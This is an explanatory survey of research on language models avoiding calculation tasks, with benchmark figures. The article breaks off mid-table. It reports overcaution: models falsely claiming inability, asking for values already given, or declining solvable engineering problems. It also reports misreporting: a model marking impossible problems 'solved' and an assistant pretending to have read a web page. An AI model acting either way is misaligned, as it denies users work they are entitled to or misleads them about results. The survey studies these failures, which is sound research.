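# Task avoidance by language models: false claims of inability and needless clarification questions on calculation tasks

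## What counts as avoiding a calculation?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a plausible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people often use them for calculations such as loan interest, unit conversions and homework problems. The reply nearly always contains a figure, right or wrong. Occasionally it instead contains a claim that the model cannot do arithmetic reliably, a claim that the problem lacks information, or a request for a number the user has already given. Such a reply is *task avoidance* if the model has not attempted a legitimate task that it had a fair chance of completing. The term describes the reply and implies no motive.

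### One sum and five replies

Someone deposits $50,000 at 5% a year, compounded weekly, and wants to know the balance after 18 months. The question comes from a set of everyday calculations that Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues assembled for *The ORCA Benchmark*. Weekly compounding means that the bank adds one fifty-second of the yearly rate each week, so every week multiplies the balance by 1 + 0.05/52, or about 1.00096. Eighteen months is a year and a half, which makes 78 weeks:

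50,000 × (1 + 0.05/52)^78 = 53,892.27

The prompt contains all the information needed for the calculation. Herambourg and colleagues gave it to five chatbots in October 2025, and all five answered with a figure. Two figures were exact, and three were wrong by between $1.82 and $16.38. None of the chatbots avoided the calculation, so the table below uses invented replies to show what avoidance would look like on the same question. The first reply in the table is the correct answer, and the other four are invented.

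| Reply | Attempt or avoidance? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "$53,892.27." | Attempt | Right answer |
| "$53,750.00." (invented) | Attempt | Wrong sum |
| "I cannot do precise calculations." (invented) | Avoidance | False inability claim |
| "How often is interest compounded?" (invented) | Avoidance | False clarification question |
| "Use A = P(1 + r/n)^(nt)." (invented) | Avoidance | Formula with no result |

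An *attempt* is a response that carries the calculation through to an answer, right or wrong. The $53,750 reply is wrong because it adds a year and a half of simple interest instead of compounding, but it still counts as an attempt. Accuracy and avoidance are therefore separate measurements, and a model can do poorly on one and well on the other.

A *false inability claim* is a model's statement that it cannot do a task when a test shows that it can. The third reply counts as one only if a test shows that the model can do the sum, because the same words would be honest and useful from a model that gets sums like this one wrong.

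A *false clarification question* is a request for information that the prompt already contains or that the task does not need. One example is "How often is interest compounded?", because the prompt includes the word "weekly". Another would be "Which bank holds the account?", because the answer does not affect the calculation.

A reply that gives only the formula is hard to classify because the mathematics is correct but the user still has no balance. Herambourg and colleagues have one category for incomplete answers, which contain only part of the required output, and another, "refusal/deflection", for safety refusals or generic advice in place of a computation. A bare formula could plausibly go into either. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) used a second language model to classify written solutions as mainly working towards an answer or mainly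 recognising that the problem had none. Under that rule, an unfinished calculation counts as an attempt. Treating it as avoidance is stricter and follows from what the user asked for, but it means that two studies could report different amounts of avoidance for identical replies.

A hedged answer, such as "I can't be exact, but it should be roughly $53,900", counts as an attempt because it gives a number, even if an imprecise one. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that withhold answers, calls this kind of reply partial abstention.

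### When withholding an answer is right

*Abstention* is the general term for withholding an answer, whether or not that is the right choice. Wen and colleagues use three scores between 0 and 1 to define when a system should abstain. The score a(x) is the degree to which the query x can be answered, c(x, y) is the model's confidence in its draft response y, and h is how well the query and response fit human values, including safety. If any score is 0, the system should abstain completely. If all three are 1, it should answer. For cases in between, the designer decides how to combine the scores.

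On the savings question, a and h are both 1, because the information is complete and learning a bank balance harms nobody. Within this scheme, only c could then explain a refusal. A model that declines the sum either has low confidence in its arithmetic or is declining for a reason the scheme does not cover. If its confidence is low, we would still want to know whether that is warranted.

A *safety refusal* is a separate case in which the model declines because the request counts as harmful, illegal or against policy. Wen and colleagues include such refusals under abstention. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate the two and reserve "abstention" for cases where the model has no sufficient basis for a reliable answer. A false claim of inability to calculate compound interest fits neither term well, because the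 request is harmless and the model has a sufficient basis for an answer.

Now take the interest rate out of the prompt. No single balance follows any more, and the result is an *underspecified problem*, one that lacks information needed to fix one answer. "What is the interest rate?" would be needless in reply to the original prompt and is exactly right in reply to this one. Whether a problem is solvable and whether the model attempts it are separate matters, and crossing them gives four cases:

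| | The model attempts it | The model declines it |
|---|---|---|
| **Solvable problem** | Ordinary attempt: "$53,892.27", or a wrong figure | **Task avoidance**: "How often is interest compounded?" |
| **Unsolvable problem** (no rate given) | Invented answer: a balance based on a made-up rate | Justified abstention: "What is the interest rate?" |

Only the top right-hand cell counts as avoidance. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues, who gave models matched solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems, call this false abstention. The *avoidance rate* is the share of solvable tasks that a model does not attempt, so a model that declines 20 out of 1,000 solvable tasks has a rate of 2%, regardless of how many unsolvable problems it also declines.

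Much of the research on unsolvable mathematics concerns the diagonally opposite cell of the table, where a model confidently answers a question that has no answer. *Soohak*, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, includes questions rejected during quality control because of logical flaws or missing assumptions. *Soohak* (2026) rewards a "diagnostic refusal", in which the model indicates that the question has no well-defined answer as written, ideally with a short explanation. It gives no credit for a specific answer or for a refusal that ignores the mathematics, so "I cannot do precise calculations" would fail even on a flawed question, where declining to answer is correct. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, a news report on the test, the best model caught just under half of the flawed questions and the Qwen3 family caught fewer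 than 3%.

*ReliableMath* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar grid, with three outcomes each for solvable and unsolvable problems. Success is giving the right answer or correctly saying that none exists, refusal is saying "I don't know", and everything else is failure. The paper ranks success above refusal and refusal above failure for both kinds of problem, so an honest "I don't know" beats a wrong answer even when the problem is solvable. The ten models tested, from 2024 and 2025, refused at most 0.64% of the solvable problems. This is weaker evidence against avoidance than it looks, because a needless question or a false verdict of "unsolvable" would count as failure, just like a wrong answer.

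### Solvable by whom?

The word "solvable" covers two conditions, that the problem has one answer and that the model has a fair chance of finding it. The first fails when the problem's premises contradict each other or leave something open, and the second fails when a solution exists but this particular model cannot reach it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, argue that models tend to confuse these two failures, and they train a model to label inherently unsolvable problems differently from problems beyond its capacity. A case belongs in the top row of the four-case table only if both conditions hold, so a model that declines a sum it would get wrong nine times in ten is not avoiding the calculation.

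Peng and colleagues offer a way to make the idea of a fair chance at solving a problem concrete. During training, they run the model on the same problem several times and compare its success rate with a target threshold. The training rewards the model for saying the problem is too hard when the rate is below the threshold and discourages it from saying so when the rate is above. Researchers still have to choose the threshold, and an avoidance rate will depend on that choice.

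The answer also depends on what the model has to work with. Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024), in *Defining Boundaries*, drew up a list of tasks that are infeasible for language models, and "Book a flight for me next month" is on it. That was correct for the systems they had in mind, which handled text and had no outside tools. An *agent*, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, might book the flight. Arithmetic is subject to the same shift. A *reasoning model*, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, can get through sums that defeat a model answering in one go, and an agent can hand the sum to a calculator program. An inability claim can thus be true of one product and false of the next one built on much the same model. (The models that Zhang and colleagues studied mostly had the opposite fault, as it happens. Faced with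 tasks beyond them, they tended to try anyway.)

People can disagree even about whether a problem has one answer. In one prompt, Herambourg and colleagues gave GPT-5 four elastic properties of a metal composite and asked for its stress concentration factor. GPT-5 replied that the given information did not determine it. They marked this as a refusal, on the grounds that the required formula can be derived from the numbers supplied. But a stress concentration factor measures how much a hole or notch raises the local stress in a part, and the prompt mentions neither. The expected answer seems to assume a particular shape. An engineer might reasonably count GPT-5's reply as a justified abstention, which belongs in the bottom right-hand cell of the table.

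### "Cannot" and "should not"

Models learn to decline requests mostly in *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, written by people or other models. Some of these responses are refusals, so the model learns to refuse. Developers then use ratings and other rewards to make the responses people prefer more likely.

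For *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected over 8,600 refusals from public datasets and built a taxonomy of 16 categories in two branches. "Should not" refusals are those where compliance would be wrong, for example because the request is illegal or would expose someone's private details. This branch also includes refusals that follow from a developer's instructions, and one of the examples concerns mathematics. A developer sets the model up as a tutor who must not give away answers, and when a student demands the full solution, the model offers a hint instead. The model could have given the answer but had a legitimate reason to withhold it.

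In a "cannot" refusal, the supposed obstacle is a limitation of the model or a problem with the request. For example, the model may have no way to draw a picture, or the question may rest on a false premise. Two of the "cannot" categories matter for calculation.

The first is called Skills. Its description gives the example of a model that may decline to evaluate a complex expression, instead of making up an answer, because it knows that it lacks the mathematical ability. In the worked example, the user asks for 987654 multiplied by 123456 (the product is 121,931,812,224). The model replies that it cannot perform such large multiplications accurately and recommends a calculator. According to the note underneath, the AI "admits its skill level limitation", which presupposes that the model's claim is true.

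The second category is Missing Context, for sound instructions that leave out something the model needs. Examples are a request to fix a program that the user hasn't supplied, and a request for the nearest restaurant, where the model asks for a location. A clarification question therefore counts as a refusal in this taxonomy, even when it is the only sensible response. "How often is interest compounded?" would presumably go into the same category as the question about location, although only the interest question is needless.

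Von Recum and colleagues had hoped for mutually exclusive categories but gave up. Their counterexample is a request to calculate π to 10^30 digits and show each digit as a frame of a video. No model has the skill to do the calculation, and a text model has no means of producing a video, so the refusal fits two categories. They conclude that for almost any set of categories, someone can construct a request that falls under all of them. In the actual data, four people independently labelled 501 refusals, and all four chose the same category in only 27% of cases. The sample deliberately favoured unusual refusals, so agreement was lower than it would be on ordinary ones. But part of the disagreement arose because models often decline in one short sentence, such as "I can't help with that", and annotators have to guess the reason.

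The taxonomy has two larger gaps for the study of avoidance. First, it leaves out responses that fail to do the task without openly declining it. Von Recum and colleagues regard those as malfunctions, so the response that gives the formula but no result would not appear in their data. Second, they sort refusals by the reason given or implied, without asking whether it is true. In a second example under Skills, the user writes "Solve this complex integral without step-by-step guidance", and the model replies that the calculation is too complex. The prompt as printed contains no integral, so missing information would have been the better reason, but the example is classified under Skills because the reply appeals to a lack of skill.

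One paper leaves the question of which refusals are appropriate outside its scope, since the answer often involves ethical considerations that vary with culture and law. That is understandable for a request such as someone's private phone number. A refusal to do a calculation is easier to judge, because one can run the task again and tell the model to give an answer anyway. If this *forced attempt* produces the correct answer, say $53,892.27, there is good reason to doubt that the model was unable to do the calculation.

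## How often do models decline calculations, and which models do it?

Chatbots very rarely decline everyday calculations. By the most direct count, they do so in about three replies in a thousand. A few models decline hard engineering problems much more often, but they also solve few of them, so it is less clear that they could have solved the ones they declined.

Published figures are scarce, partly because of how benchmarks are scored. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts a refusal as a wrong answer so that a model cannot raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. As a result, its accuracy table does not separate refusals from wrong answers.

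### Everyday calculations

The savings question discussed earlier is one of 500 prompts in the ORCA benchmark. Herambourg and colleagues based each prompt on a calculator from the Omni Calculator website, which also supplied the correct answer. The topics include finance, health, construction, physics and unit conversion, and the team left out the most trivial questions. In October 2025 they gave all 500 prompts to five chatbots through their web interfaces.

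Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. An answer had to match the calculator's displayed figure exactly after rounding, so Gemini's answer of 31.8 for a body mass index counted as wrong because the calculator showed 31.9.

Together, these scores imply 1,138 wrong answers out of 2,500. Herambourg and colleagues sorted them into eight categories:

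| Category | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unit or rounding | 31.8 instead of 31.9 | 34.7% |
| Calculation | A miscounted number of lottery combinations | 33.4% |
| Formula or method | The wrong formula for the area of a star | 13.4% |
| Wrong assumption | A six-week-old puppy has a quarter of its adult weight | 11.8% |
| Wrong parameters | A circuit's total current applied to each lamp | 4.7% |
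| Incomplete answer | An area without the perimeter | 1.3% |
| Refusal or deflection | A medical disclaimer instead of a result | 0.6% |
| Hallucination | An invented reference | 0.1% |

About 7 of the 2,500 replies (roughly 0.3%) were refusals or deflections, which made up 0.6% of the 1,138 errors. Seven replies are far too few to rank the five chatbots by how often they decline.

The 0.3% is only a rough measure of avoidance. Some of the seven replies may be safety refusals, and GPT-5's reply about the metal composite may have been justified. Removing such cases would lower the rate. But some of the roughly 15 incomplete answers may be bare formulas. Counting all 15 as avoidance would give 22 replies, or 0.9%, which is probably a generous upper limit. The low refusal rates that Xue and colleagues found on solvable mathematics problems are also consistent with a low rate of avoidance.

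Four of the seven authors belong to Omni Calculator's research team, and the company has an interest in showing that chatbots calculate badly. Strict marking helps it do so by producing more errors, but hardly affects the 0.3%, because the total stays at 2,500 replies. The company would also have little reason to hide refusals, since they make chatbots look bad too. A bigger limitation is that the five chatbots are more than a year old.

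### Requests for a number in old chat logs

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for real conversations. In the paper's 2026 revision, 138 of 450 conversations (30.7%) contained an explicit refusal. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of over a million chats recorded between April 2023 and May 2024, in which users talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through a free website. The assistant had no web access, calculator or way to run code.

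Most of the gap comes from how the researchers chose those 450 conversations. They started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code, used language models to flag those in which the user seemed to expect an ability that the assistant lacked, and then read the flagged conversations themselves. Users typically wanted the assistant to open a web page, draw a picture or remember an earlier chat. "I cannot browse the internet" was a true and useful reply to a request to open a web page, but the assistant sometimes pretended to have read the page instead. A higher refusal rate would therefore have been better for most of this sample.

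O'Brien and colleagues labelled 85 conversations in which the user treated the assistant as a calculator, whether or not it gave the right answer. The requests range from "1+1" to 56^79 × 9206, which has 143 digits. About 22 of the 85 conversations (25.9%) contained an explicit refusal. This is the study's closest figure to an avoidance rate, but the true rate could be higher or lower.

The measured refusal rate could be too high because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I cannot" anywhere in the assistant's messages. If the assistant said it could not run Python but still did the calculation, the conversation would count as a refusal. They also left out conversations in which the user seemed content with a program instead of a number, which makes refusals more common among those that remain.

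The figure could be too low because the search misses replies that supply a program without a result or an apology. In 44 of the 85 conversations, the assistant brought up Python first, typically instead of doing the calculation. One user wrote back, "i do not meant in python, just a normal math question". Another user asked a probability question, and the assistant replied that working it out by hand would be excessively complex. After the user suggested an approximation and told it to solve the problem, it answered about 1.62%.

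Across all 450 conversations, the refusal rate was 36.0% for GPT-3.5 and 27.2% for GPT-4. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for some users contributing several conversations (p = 0.079). They chose not to interpret it. Even a clear difference would have been weak evidence about arithmetic, because four out of five conversations concerned something else.

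### Engineering problems with a known limit

Measuring how often models avoid calculations requires problems that certainly have an answer and a clear way for the model to decline. Yang and Wang (2026), two engineers at Santa Clara University, built such a test in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, although they were mainly interested in impossible problems. Their problems involve a steel beam on three supports, which collapses when the load passes a certain multiple of its starting value, and a spinning turbine disk, which bursts above a certain speed.

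Two independent computer programs calculated each limit. The researchers then set the load or speed a known percentage below the limit to make the problem solvable, or above it to make the problem impossible. For example, a beam cannot carry a load 30% above its collapse load, so there is no correct figure for the bending left in the beam afterwards.

In October 2026 they gave 12 models 38 solvable and 38 impossible problems of this kind. Each prompt asked for four or five quantities and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", with no hint that some problems might be impossible. The models had to work without tools. Declining a solvable problem counted as a false alarm.

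Eleven of the 12 models declined none of the solvable problems. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, which declined 18 of 38. The table compares it with four others:

| Model | Solvable: solved (of 38) | Solvable: declined (of 38) | Impossible: declined (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 38 | 0 | 19 |
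| GPT-6-Sol (OpenAI) | 30 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-6-Luna (OpenAI) | 6 | 18 | 29 |

The published scores imply that GPT-6-Luna declined 15 of the 20 solvable beam problems but only 3 of the 18 solvable disk problems. It attempted the other five beam problems and got two fully right.

Given that record, GPT-6-Luna may have been unable to solve many of the problems it declined. But when Yang and Wang asked for only the collapse load or burst speed, it was accurate enough on 8 of 10 questions, so it could do at least part of the work. Requiring it to attempt the 18 problems it declined would show how many it could have finished.

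In a later experiment on why GPT-6-Luna declines, the model received 20 new solvable disks under four versions of the full question. It declined between 10 and 13 of them under each version, including the two with a note that the speed was below the burst limit. When asked only whether the disk could reach the stated speed, it did not wrongly answer no for any of the 20. A mistaken belief that the disks would burst therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the refusals. In some replies the model did state a wrong limit, and in others it cited difficulty or claimed that the solution was not unique.

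The researchers counted calls that ended without a reply separately from those in which the model declined. Gemini 4 Argon gave no reply for 4 of the 20 solvable beams because it reached the 45-minute time limit. A timeout also leaves the user without an answer, but the model hasn't claimed that it can't do the calculation.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to declining

How well a model calculates does not determine whether it will say that a problem has no answer. Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 both solved every solvable problem, but Opus 5.5 declined all 38 impossible ones and Opus 5 declined only 10. GPT-6-Sol solved fewer problems than Opus 5 but declined far more of the impossible ones.

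Imprecise arithmetic cannot explain why Opus 5 accepted so many impossible beams. In separate questions about the limit, every model's median error was at most 0.014%, while some of the accepted loads exceeded the limit by 10% or 30%. Opus 5 could also recognise impossible designs. When Yang and Wang gave it 40 new ones and asked only whether the structure could reach the stated load or speed, it correctly said no to all 40. But when they asked for the full set of answers, it accepted 21 of the same 40 as solved. In some replies, it noted that the load exceeded the limit but still reported "solved".

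In a test on new beams, Opus 5 declined more often when the question asked for more quantities that stay valid after collapse. It declined 14 of 20 impossible beams when the question asked for no valid quantities and 18 of 20 when it asked for three. The researchers were testing whether the model accepts an impossible beam to keep its other answers, since three of the four quantities requested originally stay valid and a status of "cannot solve" would discard them. If that were the reason, Opus 5 should have declined less often when the question asked for more valid quantities.

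All of this concerns models that decline too little. Needless declining may be more closely tied to ability, since the only model that declined solvable problems was also the weakest at solving them. But Yang and Wang's earlier study, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), shows that weakness alone does not produce refusals. It tested 14 models on 30 pairs of problems, each with a solvable and an impossible version. Gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model from OpenAI, declined 14 of the 30 solvable versions, each time citing only the difficulty of computing by hand. It had solved none of 25 similar problems, so the claim may well have been true. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 had also solved none of the 25, yet it rarely declined.

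That study also found that models that solved more problems generally declined more of the impossible ones, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean identical rankings). This pattern did not hold among models with middling accuracy. Five models solved between 13 and 19 of the 25 problems, but they declined anywhere from 3 to 28 of the 30 impossible ones.

### Differences between families and kinds of task

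GPT-6-Luna declined almost half of its solvable problems, while the other three OpenAI models, six Anthropic models and two Google models in the test declined none. Avoidance therefore varied more among OpenAI's models than between companies, which gives little support to the idea that one developer's models are especially prone to it.

Statistics exams offer a comparison across generations. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions and recorded when a model wrote a response but reached no definite answer. These are the oldest and newest models they tested from each developer's main line, with their percentages converted into numbers of questions:

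| Model | Right | Wrong | No conclusion | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49 | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 47 | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude 4.6 | 50 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 40 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Grok 2 | 46 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

(The oldest OpenAI model in the study was actually GPT-4o, which reached no conclusion on 7 questions. GPT-5 appears here because it had the highest rate of all 15.)

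Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, left fewer questions without a conclusion. GPT-5.4 left 16 fewer questions unanswered than GPT-5, counting blank responses as unanswered, but it got only 5 more right and 11 more wrong. Grok 4.3, by contrast, got more questions right than Grok 2, got fewer wrong and left fewer unanswered.

These are not avoidance rates, because many of the questions tested concepts and involved no calculation, and some could not be answered as given. In one exam, some questions relied on the result of an earlier question, but the models saw each question on its own. Another 24 questions across the exams required the model to read an image. McGee and colleagues say that "no conclusion" was often a sign that the model had recognised missing information.

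GPT-5 reached no conclusion on 19.2% of the statistics questions. On the everyday sums in the ORCA test, ChatGPT-5's refusal rate would have been only 1.4% even if it had made all seven refusals. The difference in tasks probably explains much of that gap, but the way the models were accessed might too. McGee and colleagues sent their questions through the developers' programming interfaces, while Herambourg and colleagues used the public chatbots.

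### How far wording and interface change the rates

A model's refusal rate can change with the form of the question even when the subject stays the same. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) tested eight models on questions about their preferences, rather than calculations, in several formats. The models refused most often, 8.6% of the time, when asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes. The paper concludes that a refusal rate is specific to a combination of model and question format, so the rate in one format is a poor guide to the rate in another.

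The engineering tests contain several features that could have a similar effect. Their prompts offer "cannot solve" as an option, unlike an ordinary user's question. They also forbid tools, so output that mentions the difficulty of computing by hand may result from a restriction that most users would never impose. The models ran inside three different command-line programs, each with its own background instructions, which makes comparisons between developers less reliable.

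Changing the answer form had mixed effects. In the earlier study, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect. Opus 4.8 then declined all 30 impossible problems, up from 9. But it also declined 2 of the 30 solvable problems, up from none, and solved only 19, down from 24.

The number of problems a model declined sometimes varied even when the wording stayed the same. Opus 5 declined 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 impossible problems in three runs. In a new run about a day after the first collection began, it declined 12. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the name or whether its answers vary that much.

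A scoring rule had the largest effect on how often models declined solvable problems. In the mechanical-limits study, Yang and Wang told eight models that a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine and "cannot solve" would score zero. The prompt also told the models to answer only if they were more than 90% confident, the level above which answering has a positive expected score. Five of the eight still declined none of the solvable problems. GPT-6-Luna's refusals rose from 18 to 31 out of 38, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from none to 10.

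The number of problems Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 declined rose from zero to 23 out of 38. It had solved 31 of the 38 under the ordinary prompt, so it declined at least 16 that it had previously solved.

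## When do models ask for information they already have?

A model can avoid a calculation without declining it by asking the user for information it does not need. The most direct evidence comes from mathematics problems, where five reasoning models from 2025 asked for clarification on about 1.7% of complete problems and failed to ask on 78% of problems that lacked information. Most researchers have focused on the failure to ask, so they report needless questions mainly as a side result.

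### Stated, derivable or undetermined

Models treat a complete problem as incomplete in three kinds of reply, and each kind needs a different check. The table shows invented replies to the earlier savings question, which specifies weekly compounding over 18 months.

| What the model does | Invented reply | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a value stated in the prompt | "How often is interest compounded?" | Find the word "weekly" |
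| Asks for a value it could derive or look up | "How many weeks will the money be in the account?" | Work out 1.5 × 52 = 78 |
| Claims that no single answer exists | "The balance can't be determined from this." | Derive the answer and see whether any other fits |

Questions about stated values are the easiest to detect, because a researcher can list the values in each prompt and compare them with what the model asks for. Questions about derivable values take more judgement. A model should not need to ask how many weeks are in a year and a half, but an agent that has to search forty folders for a sales figure might reasonably ask where it is.

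A claim that no answer exists is the hardest to check, because refuting it means producing the answer and showing that it doesn't depend on an assumption that isn't in the prompt.

Lists of model errors do not always include needless questions. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that grade other models' replies, using generated pairs of conversations in which one conversation has a deliberate flaw. The seven types of flaw include answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant and refusing for lack of information when the answer is available, but none is a needless question. Because the researchers planted the flaws themselves, the paper does not measure how often assistants make these errors.

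### Complete and incomplete mathematics problems

To measure false clarification questions, researchers need problems known to be complete and incomplete versions for which a question would be right. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, built such a set from two collections of problems with known answers. In one original problem, a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute and the question is its speed in inches per second (the answer is 4). The researchers removed the speed to make one incomplete version and the question to make another. They produced 1,311 incomplete problems in all, and the published percentages imply that they tested these alongside 509 complete ones.

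Five reasoning models saw each problem in two forms. In one form, the prompt contained only the problem. In the other, it also told the model to ask a clarification question if it needed information. The table combines the two collections:

| Model | Asked on incomplete problems: problem alone | Asked on incomplete problems: told it could ask | Asked on complete problems: problem alone | Asked on complete problems: told it could ask |
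|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 14% | 48% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 Plus | 24% | 52% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 45% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Grok 3 mini | 27% | 53% | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 23% | 50% | 1.4% | 5.3% |

The instruction roughly doubled both kinds of question. Across the five models, justified questions rose from 22% to 50% of incomplete problems, and false ones rose from 1.7% to 3.7% of complete problems. The cost varied a good deal between models. DeepSeek R1 asked only slightly more false questions when told it could ask, while Claude 3.7 asked almost four times as many. (A small model that the researchers trained to ask went further still, with false questions on 13% of the complete problems in the harder collection.)

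The harder collection, Omni-MATH, consists of competition problems. It accounts for 42 of the 44 false questions that the models asked when they saw the problem alone. Hard problems may make a model more likely to ask for help, or some of the competition problems may be unclear as written, in which case a few of the 42 questions were sensible. Another model decided which replies contained a question, and at rates this low a handful of wrong labels would noticeably change the results.

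The models sometimes failed to ask about a missing premise even after identifying that it was missing. Huang and colleagues could read the intermediate reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus, and in roughly a fifth of these failures, the reasoning mentioned the need to ask. One example included the sentence "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer", followed by a draft question, but the model then answered the user without asking it.

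Models are therefore far more likely to miss a needed question on an incomplete problem than to ask a needless one on a complete problem. Which error users see more often also depends on how many of their problems are incomplete. At rates of 78% and 1.7%, the two errors would be equally frequent if about one problem in 46 lacked information. If fewer did, needless questions would outnumber missed ones.

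### Clear and ambiguous factual questions

Models also tend not to ask for clarification when a factual question has several meanings. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 425 had one clear meaning and 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses took the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. None of the questions tests calculation, but including both kinds again allows a comparison between needed and needless requests for clarification.

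The six GPT models asked for clarification on less than 1% of either kind of question. The Claude family asked most, mainly because of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked about 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones. (The paper calls its two Claude models version 3.5 nearly throughout, but one table in the appendix labels them 4.5.)

Haiku asked for clarification on 23 clear questions and 28 ambiguous ones. Although its asking rate was only 5%, nearly half of its requests were needless, and it was no more likely to ask when a question was ambiguous. It is therefore useful to report both the share of complete problems on which a model asks a question and the share of its questions that are needless. An overall asking rate gives neither figure. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) is an early precedent for counting both kinds of error, and sorts replies to multiple-choice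 questions in a grid of answerable and unanswerable items.

Not all of Haiku's 23 needless questions were avoidance, either. Su and Cardie's count includes replies that both answered the question and asked for clarification. Haiku gave some kind of answer to 95.5% of the clear questions, so it left at most 4.5% of them unanswered.

Adding context made the models ask for clarification even less often. When each question came with relevant Wikipedia passages, Haiku's rate of asking fell from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear questions and from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous ones. The passages therefore removed about nine in ten of its needless questions, but also about half of its useful ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited less, because it asked hardly any needless questions even without the passages, and its rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting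 passages as a sign that a question is answerable, without working out whether it still has several meanings.

The "knowing" in the paper's title refers to a separate test, in which the researchers asked each model whether a question was ambiguous. GPT-4o correctly said yes for 80% of the ambiguous questions, but it also said yes for 62% of the clear ones, so much of its apparent success came from a tendency to call any question ambiguous. When it had to answer the clear questions instead, it never asked for clarification.

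### Telling a model to look for faults

GPT-4o's result may mean that a model told to look for a fault will report one whether or not it exists. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this in a small pilot with 240 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the questions rested on a false assumption, and the other half were sound.

With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B, a small downloadable model from Meta, explicitly disputed none of the 240 questions. When Wagner added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering, the model disputed 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. One of its objections was that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not distinguish between the two groups, disputing 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

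These figures would be worse in ordinary use. With equal numbers of false-premise and sound questions, about 56% of Llama's objections were to questions with a false premise. In the collection that Wagner drew from, only about a quarter of the questions rest on a false assumption. At that rate, only about 30% of Llama's objections would be to such questions. Even those objections could be mistaken, since an automated check confirmed a correct objection for only 47% of the false-premise questions.

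Llama's internal activity held more information about false premises than its replies did. Wagner trained a simple classifier on that activity and gave the fault-finding instruction only for the 35% of questions that the classifier rated most suspect. Llama then disputed 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. When Wagner gave the instruction for the same number of questions picked at random, Llama disputed 26% of the false premises and 20% of the sound questions.

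The 57% figure is not a good estimate for calculation tasks, because both models are small and date from 2024, and disputing a premise differs from asking for a number. In the mathematics study, larger models that were told they could ask questions asked false ones on only 3.7% of complete problems. Yang and Wang's engineering prompts offered "cannot solve" as a status, and 11 of 12 recent models never used it on a solvable problem. But those prompts only allowed the models to object, while Wagner told the model to search for something to object to. Adding "check that you have all the information you need" to a calculation prompt is closer to what Wagner did, and nobody seems to have measured its effect.

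### Agents that can question a user

An agent can often find a missing value by opening a file or searching a database, so it has more opportunities to ask for something it could have looked up. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this with tasks in office work, programming and the use of online tools. They removed one or two pieces of information from each task to make 285 incomplete versions. The agents could ask questions of a user simulated by another model, and their instructions included a warning that critical information might be missing.

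Pu and colleagues had a judge model look for several faults in the agents' questions. Three of its labels bear on false clarification:

- A *redundant* question repeats an earlier one or asks for information already provided.
- An *unnecessary* question asks about information that the researchers had not removed or that the task clearly states.
- A question about *inferable* information asks for something that the agent could have discovered by exploring.

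The "over-clarification" category covers redundant questions, unnecessary questions, and asking three or more questions for little benefit. Questions about information that could be inferred fall into a separate category, for questions aimed at the wrong target. The published rates by model cover only these broad categories, so they do not show how often an agent asked for a value that was in its instructions.

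| Model | Trials with questions | Over-clarification | Under-clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 38% | 21% |
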